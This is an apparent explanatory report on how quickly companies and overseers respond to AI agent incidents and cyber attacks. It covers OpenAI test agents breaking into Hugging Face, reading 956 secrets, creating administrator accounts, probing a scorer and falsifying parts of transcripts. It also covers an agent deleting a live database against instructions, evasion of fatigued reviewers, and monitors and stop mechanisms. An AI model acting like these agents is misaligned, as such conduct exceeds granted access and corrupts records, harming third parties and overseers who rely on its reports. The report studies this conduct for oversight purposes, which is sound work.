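After the attack, Hugging Face used language models to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events, and reconstructed the intrusion in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack code from an attacker. Noze names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among these models. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own computers. The agents had been running with their safeguards off, so in this case safeguards delayed only the defenders. Hugging Face does not regard this as an argument against safeguards, but advises companies to have a suitable model ready before an incident.

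### From the alert on 19 July to a complete stop

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised the alert on Sunday 19 July after detecting unusual requests on the company's own research systems, not because of the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had gone on attacking those systems after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. The alert came at 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and responders began stopping the tests five hours and 34 minutes later.

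Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised it. After nearly four hours, they had full control of one of the underlying machines and then created a new administrator account. They also solved one of the test's challenges in the intended way, three minutes before the stop began. OpenAI deleted the new account at 00:55 the next morning, eight hours after the agents created it.

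Carrying out the decision took much longer than making it. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. OpenAI had shut down the model family's known workloads by 23 July, and stopped all training and use of the main model two days later. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running. A complete stop took ten days from the alert because OpenAI had no single switch that covered every place where these models were running.

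OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's help to understand what had happened. Its own monitoring had never detected the intrusion at Hugging Face. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it got in touch again about some Hugging Face credentials that its investigators had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials because its attacker had stolen them, so the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

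The main alerts all came at weekends. The alert of 27 June came on a Saturday, the server failed on Saturday 4 July (a US public holiday), and the intrusion into Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Nobody has shown that staffing caused the delays. But agents work at the same pace all week, so a company's response time at 5 a.m. on a Sunday matters more than its average.

### Lags in other incidents of 2026

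Anthropic also found out late that its models had broken into outside organisations. It disclosed the break-ins on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest of them, which happened during tests in April. In another case involving OpenAI, agents entered a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, on 18 June. OpenAI found out in August, between 44 and 74 days later. It reported the entry to the government on 10 September, at least ten days after finding out and 84 days after the entry.

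These intervals show how long outsiders went without the information they needed to protect themselves. They are not strictly response times, because a company may stop an agent long before it tells anyone, and an agent's run may end by itself without anyone noticing. The interval was the shortest of the three in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI disclosed its role ten days after the break-in and a day after discovering it. OpenAI was able to do this partly because Hugging Face had detected the attack and published an account.

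### Gaps and disagreements in the accounts

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days in all. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, too long for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. Some messages from the agents under investigation were missing from their data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions except what the text points out. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They knew that their work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and admit that this influenced some of their judgements in drafting.

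Their remit is a more serious limitation for assessing response times. They concentrated on 7–13 July and did not examine how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. OpenAI is therefore the only source for who knew what in May and June and for what happened on 19 July. The company did publish the unflattering advice of 27 June, which is evidence of its candour, but no outsider has confirmed the rest of its account.

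The accounts also differ on what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face believed they were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) said the same in its first disclosure. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the right code for their task but expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained it honestly. OpenAI's version did not include that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the code, and the attack did nothing for their scores. If this account is right, guarding the solutions more closely would not have removed the motive, but taking the impossible tasks out of the test might have.

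The accounts also differ on whether agents altered records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs that its scorers and monitors use. Both statements can be true if they concern different records, but the discrepancy matters to anyone who relies on transcripts to find out what an agent did. Smaller differences are easier to explain. Willison's summary gives 16 July, rather than 17 July, as the date OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face. noze reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to its code, while OpenAI says that agents altered a private repository and proposed a change that never took effect.

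### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's main change to detection is to have AI monitors read the reasoning its models write before they act, including during training and testing. Its monitoring previously concentrated on agents that help its own staff write software. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. The most serious alerts now page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment.

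OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitor on a known case, after learning what to look for. Such a monitor also depends on agents continuing to write down their intentions, and on the monitoring model not sharing their blind spots.

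Paging people earlier would not have been enough on 27 June, when they received the alert, investigated it and let the test continue. The more important change is that OpenAI now expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so under this rule the test should have stopped. Allowing half an hour for notification and half an hour for checking, the agents would still have carried out about 160 actions at their average rate. A pause after that hour would have been soon enough at Hugging Face, and on 19 July it would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets. It would come too late to stop anything as fast as the Slammer worm.

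The rule will disrupt a lot of work if the monitors are often wrong. If a monitor watches 20,000 agents and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises 20 false alarms. If staff cannot clear five of those in time, they must pause the work five times for nothing. Researchers who lose time will press for a less sensitive monitor or a more generous reading of "false", so it matters who has the final say. OpenAI has promised to set out which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

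OpenAI has also narrowed its research agents' access to networks and separated them more strictly from the machines they run on. These limits work even if nobody notices an attack. In OpenAI's early experiments, the instructions and software that surround its commercial models cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but that may not be enough with so many agents. If 700 agents took part in July, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and a single agent found the 14 credentials and passed them on.

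Some of the changes were still unfinished when OpenAI described them at the end of August. It was developing a tool to halt all tests of a given kind at once, which could have shortened the ten days it took to reach a complete stop in July. It was also working on a way to end a test automatically if the person paged does not answer quickly. The agents would then stop if a page went unanswered on a Sunday morning, whereas in July they kept going until somebody intervened.

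## Automatic defence of computer networks, and the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Many companies already let security software act against an intruder before anyone has read the alert, because an intruder may need only minutes and people need hours to respond. But a fast defence can also do great harm by itself. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software disabled about 8.5 million computers running it.

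### How fast intruders move

The most quoted figures on attackers' speed come from the security firm CrowdStrike, which has a commercial interest in making attackers look fast. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals' average "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and their move onto another system, was 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest case took 27 seconds, and in another the intruder began copying data out within four minutes. The company calls the average a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The average leaves out every intruder whom defenders stopped on the first machine.

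In July 2026, AI agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, AISI contained the incident within about an hour of detecting it. This human response was quick for an organisation, but it took twice the average breakout time, not counting the time before anyone noticed the incident.

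AISI has also measured how well AI models can attack a network by themselves. Its test range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours in total. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

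These results are better evidence of autonomy than of speed, because AISI reports how much text the models processed but not how many hours they took. The range was also easy, since the network was small and undefended, the attacker started inside it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore says it can't tell whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Autonomy still matters to the argument from speed, because it makes simultaneous action cheaper. Attacking 50 such networks by hand would take 1,000 hours of skilled work, while an attacker with a capable model would only need to pay to run 50 copies.

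Defenders already have more alerts than they can read. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security centres that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01% came from real attacks. At a minute per alert, reading even 24,000 a day would take 50 analysts working eight-hour days, and only two or three of those alerts would come from real attacks.

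The same figures show how dangerous a careless automatic response would be. Software that isolated a computer after every alert would do so 10,000 times for each real attack. Even a filter that kept all the real alerts and removed 99.9% of the false ones would leave about ten false alerts for each attack.

### What software can do at once, and what still takes weeks

Many defensive actions take seconds once a person or program has decided on them. Software can cut a computer off from the network, cancel a stolen password or slow down traffic from a suspicious address. It can also block a worm's messages, but to contain the Slammer worm, the blocking would have had to begin within about 100 seconds.

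Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool called NodeZero. They ran it against eight computers protected by Microsoft Defender. In several consecutive early runs, Defender isolated machines, contained user accounts and stopped the tool from stealing passwords or moving between computers. The result is more credible because it is unfavourable to their employer's product. However, Defender was already on high alert because accumulated warnings from earlier runs had raised the machines' risk scores.

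An automatic response can act only on what the software detects. Prinos and Brush cite a test of eleven commercial products against four kinds of sophisticated attack, in which most products neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks. Intruders who log in with stolen passwords are especially hard to detect, because their activity looks like that of employees.

Repairing the flaw that let an intruder in takes much longer than isolating a computer. A US health research official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* put the average time to patch a vulnerability at 491 days in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* gives about 61 days for computers exposed to the internet, while attackers take about five days on average to exploit a flaw. It puts the engineering work at 6 to 40 hours per flaw. A machine that did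 all of this work instantly would therefore save at most one working week out of nearly nine, leaving more than seven weeks of waiting.

Owners wait partly because a patch or a new security rule can break something they rely on. Microsoft recommends running new Defender rules for 30 days in a mode that records what they would have blocked, before letting them block anything. Deciding whether to shut down a service is even harder. If an intruder may be on the server that holds a hospital's patient records, whether to disconnect it depends on who needs treatment that night, and the security software doesn't have that information.

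### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatic repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems tried to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. Under the rules described in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the systems ran for about 143 hours and the teams could not intervene. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. A repair earned three to six points and proof of a flaw one or two, and both earned fewer points the longer a system took.

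DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. (DARPA gives this as 68% of the flaws identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found.) The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues, who had the competition's database, later counted 25, of which 12 were patched.

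The systems of the teams that came second and third both stopped partway through the week, and nobody was allowed to restart them. Those teams might otherwise have scored much higher. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. An unattended defence can fail in the same way without its owner noticing, just as the Ohio grid operators did not notice when their alarm software stopped.

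Speed also came with some loss of accuracy. The two leading teams' patches were correct 84% and 79% of the time, but two other teams' patches were correct only 32% and 23% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then tested two simpler AI tools on the same flaws in easier conditions. One of them, Claude Code, passed every automatic check with its patches for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its work on 20 of those. Some patches hid the symptom and left the flaw in place, and one made an image program draw edges in the wrong colours. The reviewers spent two person-weeks on both tools' patches, or roughly 45 minutes per flaw for each tool, which is about as long as the competing systems had needed to produce a patch.

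DARPA released four of the seven systems to the public on the day of the results and offered $1.4 million in prizes for building the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues see practical obstacles, because the systems ran on large cloud clusters and cost hundreds of dollars per challenge, while many open-source projects depend on a few people with little money.

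### Giving defenders a head start

In 2026 AI companies began giving some defenders their strongest models early. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a testing alliance with rival AI laboratories and other companies. The Decoder reports that partners also received the newer version that did better on AISI's range. AISI had several of these models look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, and every one found something worth patching.

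The value of a head start depends on how fast owners install patches. If defenders have a model 90 days before attackers get one as good, an organisation that patches in 60 days can close the flaws found in the first month. A hospital that takes 491 days gains almost nothing, and may be worse off if attackers can use the published patches to find the flaws. Rushing is also risky, since hurried patches may have caused some of the outages of November 2026.

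Restricted access also leaves out many defenders. The safeguards on commercial models may block requests from a small company outside a programme such as Glasswing, as they blocked Hugging Face's, and the company may have nobody who can run an open model instead.

### Seventy-eight minutes on 19 July 2024

Security products need frequent updates to recognise new attacks, and CrowdStrike sent some updates to customers' machines without the slower tests it used for new versions of its software. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company published one of these updates at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024 to gather information about possible new attack techniques. The update contained an error that crashed Windows. The Hacker News (2024) traces the crash mainly to a mismatch in the number of inputs that different parts of the software expected. The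 Stack reports that a program had approved the update by checking its contents, and that CrowdStrike had not tried it on real machines first.

CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This was a good response time for people who had to notice the crashes, find the cause and withdraw the update. But many of the affected computers crashed each time they restarted, before they could receive the corrected file. The workaround in CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert* (2024) usually required somebody to start each of these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand.

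TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports Microsoft's estimate that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The update disrupted hospitals, airlines and other organisations. Over 78 minutes, it disabled an average of about 109,000 computers a minute, more than researchers counted in the whole Slammer outbreak. Slammer had to guess addresses to find computers it could infect, whereas CrowdStrike already had a direct, trusted connection to the devices it updated.

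Recovery took days. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of its Windows sensors were back online by the afternoon of 24 July, California time, and about 99% by 29 July, when the remaining gap was within normal weekly variation. These percentages include machines that never crashed, so they overstate the share of crashed machines that staff had repaired. A shortage of repair staff slowed recovery, as it does after a large blackout. A hospital group with 5,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians, each needing a quarter of an hour per machine, would need more than 62 hours of continuous work to restore them all.

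### Sameness and staged release

The update did so much damage because the same file reached millions of similar machines within minutes. Computers running macOS, Linux or Windows 7 were unaffected, as were Windows computers that came online only after the correction. An organisation that used a different security product on half its computers would have kept that half working. But it would also have had to buy and understand two products, and would have had twice as many chances of a faulty update. A partial failure every five years may still be better than a total one every ten, particularly for a hospital that can run for a day on half its computers.

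Suppliers can reduce the danger more cheaply by releasing an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. With a first group of 0.1%, about 8,500 would have crashed.

Staged release leaves everybody outside the first group without the update for two hours. Suppose one update in 10,000 would crash all 8.5 million machines. Immediate release would then crash an average of 850 machines per update, while staging through a first group of 1% would crash about nine. If losing a machine to an attacker is as bad as losing it to a crash, the wait is worthwhile unless it would let attackers take more than about 840 machines. During an outbreak like Slammer, they would take far more. But the update of 19 July was for gathering information and blocked no known attack, so a delay would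 have done customers very little harm.

Software can also shorten the wait. A crashed computer stops reporting to the supplier, so a program could halt the release as soon as an unusual share of the first group did so. This would be an automatic barrier acting on the defence itself. It would have worked well against an immediate crash, but it could still miss a fault that appears only after a week or only on an unusual kind of machine. After the failure, CrowdStrike promised more testing, a more careful release process and more customer control over when such updates arrive.

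### Actions approved in advance

Under the "action envelope" described earlier, a machine takes pre-authorised, reversible actions immediately, and people audit them afterwards. To decide which actions qualify, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* sorts them by how much harm an error would do, whether somebody can undo it, how little time there is to act, whether an independent check exists and whether an attacker can influence the inputs.

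| Defensive action | Who decides under this scheme |
|---|---|
| Sort and rank alerts | The machine alone |
| Block an address or slow a connection, with automatic expiry | The machine, within limits set in advance |
| Isolate a working server | The machine if automatic restoration exists and has passed a test; otherwise a person approves each case |
| Install a machine-written patch | The machine, starting with a small group of computers, if it passes fixed tests and can be rolled back automatically |
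| Retrain the detection model, switch off a safeguard or widen the limits | Always a person |

The scheme makes false alarms much less disruptive. If software wrongly isolates 24 laptops a day for five minutes each, the company loses two hours of laptop time. If each laptop instead stays isolated until an administrator gets to it the next morning, the company loses 24 people's work for much of a day.

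The CrowdStrike failure shows how easily people can misjudge whether an action is reversible. The company could withdraw its file in a moment, but that did not restart the computers. People who approve a class of actions therefore have to ask whether cancelling the command would return the affected machine or person to normal. Microsoft Defender has a milder form of this problem. Prinos and Brush could release isolated computers automatically but had to release contained user accounts by hand. If Defender wrongly contained 1,000 accounts and each took two minutes to release, one administrator would need more than 33 hours.

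Operators need a way to undo an AI agent's actions even when they have given it clear instructions. During a publicised trial of an AI coding platform in 2025, an agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. The owners recovered the data because the platform had kept a copy. The platform's maker then separated its agents' working data from live data, which protects the database even if an agent ignores its instructions.

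Checking a sample of actions afterwards catches common errors more reliably than rare ones. If 2% of a system's actions are wrong, an auditor who checks 100 at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one error. If only one action in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is below 10%. An auditor who concentrates on unusual or high-stakes actions will do better, but is still likely to learn of the rarest errors from the people harmed by them. Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes, as a hypothesis not yet tested directly, that when there are a great many actions, sampling will catch more errors than having people approve each one, because tired reviewers approve without looking.

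### Provoking the defence

An attacker who knows how an automatic defence reacts can trigger it to cause harm. Many systems lock an account after several wrong passwords. If the limit is five, someone with the user names of a company's 10,000 staff can lock them all out with 50,000 wrong guesses, without breaking into anything. A defence that isolates computers can be abused in the same way. In Prinos and Brush's laboratory, old alerts were enough to make Defender treat the machines as high-risk, so an intruder might get a server isolated by setting off alarms on it.

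Making the locks expire automatically makes this attack harder. If they last 15 minutes, the attacker has to repeat the 50,000 guesses each time they expire, or about 56 a second, and that traffic is easy to spot and block. A cap on the number of actions also helps, because software that may disable only 50 accounts an hour cannot lock out a company of 10,000 before someone notices. But an intruder who has stolen 500 passwords would then keep access to most of those accounts for hours, so the software should alert a person as soon as it reaches the cap, and that person needs the authority to raise it.

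A company can also exempt its most important machines and accounts from automatic action, as Microsoft allows for user accounts. This stops an attacker from using the defence to shut down a hospital's records, but it makes the exempt accounts the best ones to steal. Those accounts need another protection, such as a second person's approval for unusual actions.

None of these measures removes the risk, so defenders have to weigh it against the harm of doing nothing. An attacker who tricks the defence into isolating a machine for five minutes causes a nuisance, whereas the theft of patient records can't be undone. Isolation is the greater risk for a machine that controls a chemical process or a power station, where even a short interruption could be dangerous.

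### When both sides use the same model

A company may use the same AI model to write its software and to check it. The benefit of the check then depends on whether the two roles fail in the same places. Let *b* be the chance that the writing model leaves a flaw in a given situation and *t* the chance that the checking model misses it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the share of situations in which a flaw gets through as

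E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all situations and Cov, the covariance, measures how far *b* and *t* rise and fall together. If both average 10% and are unrelated, 1% of situations produce a flaw that gets through. Now suppose that both models fail 91% of the time in the hardest tenth of situations and 1% of the time elsewhere. Each still averages 10%, but flaws get through in 8.3% of situations. A company that measured each model separately would underestimate the danger eightfold.

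If an attacker has the same model as the defender, the model's effect is less obvious. The attacker's copy may overlook the same flaws as the defender's, which would favour the defender. But the attacker can also test attacks on a private copy. If a disguised attack has a 1% chance of getting past the model, trying 300 different disguises gives a 95% chance of finding one that works. On the live network, nearly all the failures would have raised alerts. This danger is greatest with open models, which an attacker can run unobserved. It is another reason defenders benefit from having a model that attackers don't.

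Using several different models helps less than one might expect, because they learned from much of the same public code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which a majority vote of five models brought less than half the improvement that independent models would have given. Checks that involve no language model are more independent. For example, a company can plant a fake password that no employee has any reason to use, and have a simple program isolate any computer that tries it. A copy of the defender's model would not help an attacker tell the fake password from the real ones, because the model was never given either.

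## Supervising AI agents: handover times, approvals, stop buttons and limits on autonomy

Most plans for controlling AI agents still rely on a person who watches, approves or presses a stop button. Researchers have timed people in this role mainly in cars, where they can measure how late a reaction is to within a fraction of a second.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

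| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification switches between unknown object, vehicle and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software plans a path around her |
| 1.2 | That path is no longer possible, and the software holds back the brakes for one second |
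| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down gently |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the woman's movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. Uber had added the one-second hold because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The hold gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the hold began.

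After the hold, the software would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision. If, 1.2 seconds before impact, the brakes had instantly applied the highest force the software allowed, the car would still have hit the woman, but at about 18 miles an hour instead of 39. Uber later changed its rule on hard braking. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own collision-avoidance system, but it was inactive during Uber's tests.

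NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Uber could have checked the video of its operators but rarely did. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). Fortune also reports Uber's claim that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. The claim is plausible, but Uber was testing the software on a case its engineers already knew.

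### How long drivers need to take over

Handover time is how long a supervising person needs to take control back from an automated system. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers' handover times, which it measures from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate use of the steering wheel or brake. An earlier analysis it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds across 520 cases. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

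If the car in Tempe had alerted its driver when the radar first detected the woman, a driver who took the average handover time would have reacted with about 2.9 seconds left, some 55 metres from her. The car could stop in about 22 metres, so the alert would have come early enough. But if a car sounded an alert for every object it could not identify, its driver would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

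Averages are a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. Suppose that handover times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for data with a long tail of high values, with an average of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of half that. If a car gave 2.72 seconds' warning, about 41% of drivers would not take over in time. It would need to give 5.3 seconds to cover 95% of drivers and 7.3 seconds to cover 99%. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that studies usually report averages, even though it is the exceptionally slow drivers who have collisions.

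Drivers also need time to regain control of the car after they first move the wheel. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* measured 540 takeovers in two stages. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The second stage varied far more than the first and took as long as 21.2 seconds.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or looking at another task, and when they had practised. They also responded faster to sounds and vibrations than to purely visual requests. Age had no consistent effect.

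Liang and colleagues found that drivers take over more slowly but more safely when they have more time, up to a point. Beyond that, extra time brings little benefit, and drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Requests can also come too late. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane.

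Most of these experiments used driving simulators, and results from real cars can differ considerably. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were presumably staff whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter watching a film would respond.

Taking over from an AI agent probably takes much longer than taking over a car, because the person has to find out what the agent has done, while a driver can look up and see the road. If the agent has made 160 tool calls in a working day, reading its log at 15 seconds a call takes 40 minutes. Good measurements are scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI is either theoretical or based on controlled experiments with artificial tasks, and that studies of what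 people do at work have only begun.

### Skills and attention that fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the ones they could not automate, which are often the hardest. Operators get little practice because they rarely step in. They must also watch for rare faults, and Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep this up for much more than half an hour.

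Fading attention does not fully explain the Tempe crash, since the car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes and the operator had looked away for long periods throughout the trip. But Uber relied on her attention for safety and seldom checked whether she was watching the road.

People also tend to accept a machine's judgement even when they have reason not to, which psychologists call automation bias. The column in The Straits Times on human control of AI describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of participants let a partly automated car drive straight into an object. They had time to react but trusted the car to deal with it.

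The column also describes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator absorbs the blame when a complex system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The Tempe findings partly fit this description, because they list the operator's conduct as the probable cause and the company's decisions as contributing factors.

Airlines have reduced pilots' loss of skill by encouraging them to fly by hand occasionally. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations using AI similarly reserve a share of decisions for people to make unaided. If staff handle one case in 20 themselves, the organisation gives up about 5% of the labour it hoped to save, but it still has people who can do the work when the agents fail.

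### Approvals for 50 agents

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each of which makes 20 tool calls an hour, and sends a tenth of the calls to a person for approval. That makes 100 requests an hour. At two minutes each, they take 200 minutes to review, so the company needs more than three people reviewing full-time while the agents run. If the agents run day and night, seven days a week, it needs 14 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for breaks and holidays.

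With only three reviewers, the company would clear 90 requests an hour and the queue would grow by ten an hour. After eight hours, 80 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take about 53 minutes to reach a reviewer. The reviewers could prevent this by spending only 12 seconds less on each request, but if the company expanded to 500 agents with the same three reviewers, they would have less than 11 seconds for each. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes this argument about AI-generated material in general. People can easily produce more of it, while the capacity to check it grows slowly. Once the volume stays above that capacity, people still nominally review the material but can't check it properly.

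If reviewers approved requests without reading them, nobody might notice. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each reviewer handles 200 a day. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time and will let through one dangerous action a week. Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and warn that it can exist long before it causes a visible failure. They recommend planting known errors among the requests. If a reviewer catches only 70% of dangerous requests, the chance of catching all of ten planted ones is less than 3%, so even a small test would probably reveal the problem.

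Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when reviewers get tired. He labelled 125 actions of coding agents by how dangerous they were, and had software decide which ones to send to a reviewer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with every request, to a minimum of 20%. For ℓ requests,

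r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the minimum at the 65th request. When the software sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. Beyond a certain point, more review therefore made the simulated system less safe, because harmless requests used up the reviewer's attention.

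An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among routine ones. In Turan's simulation, when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 routine actions. When it sent 26%, the attack began to work only after about 100, though a patient attacker would still succeed by sending more routine actions first.

As Turan acknowledges, the result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed, and he did not test human reviewers. His simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue. Under the same formula, five fresh reviewers taking 25 actions each would catch everything. The simulation therefore supports rotating reviewers at least as much as sending them fewer actions.

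Turan also compared three AI models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. If human reviewers disagree as much, hiring more of them won't settle which actions need approval.

The loss of skill described in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* would make supervising agents even harder, but the paper reports no new experiment and the evidence it cites is uneven. The most relevant evidence is that experienced developers sometimes treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with the help of a language model, but this does not show that they would miss a dangerous command.

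The paper also suggests that tired reviewers could make future agents worse. If a company trains its models on what people approve, and people approve confident summaries without reading the details, the models will learn to write confident summaries. This feedback loop is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis.

The paper's remedies include asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, and giving the task to someone who doesn't benefit from approval. It also proposes tracking whether reviews get shorter as tasks get harder. That would detect fatigue, but it amounts to workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know about it can evade it by leaving requests open without reading them.

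### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

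The Act was to apply these duties from August 2026 to systems used in sensitive areas such as education and the courts, and from August 2027 to those built into regulated products such as machinery. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Many agents will never fall under Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that an agent counts as high-risk only if its intended use is in one of these categories. An ordinary coding agent generally isn't high-risk. The Act also excludes most testing before a product goes on the market, so Article 14 would not have covered OpenAI's tests in July.

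A provider can probably comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act even if its system acts faster than people can follow. The article does not require a person to approve every action, and the oversight measures it requires depend on the system's risk, autonomy and context. It may therefore be enough for a person to monitor the system and have a working stop button. But a stop button can prevent only harm that has not yet happened. Knight Capital's faulty software made almost 1,500 trades a second, so a person who pressed the button after ten seconds would have been too late to prevent about 15,000 trades.

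The provider of a fast system would need to combine the stop button with automatic limits to meet the article's purpose as well as its wording. It would also have to work out what a safe state is. If an agent is moving customer records and somebody stops it after it has deleted the old copy but before it has written the new one, the records are lost. The agent can stop safely only if it writes and checks the new copy before deleting the old one.

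The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is harder to fulfil. The Straits Times column notes that people often trust machines even after being warned not to, so an on-screen notice or a training course may satisfy an inspector without much effect on how overseers behave. A provider would have better evidence if it measured how many planted errors its customers' overseers caught.

### Limits that work without a quick reaction

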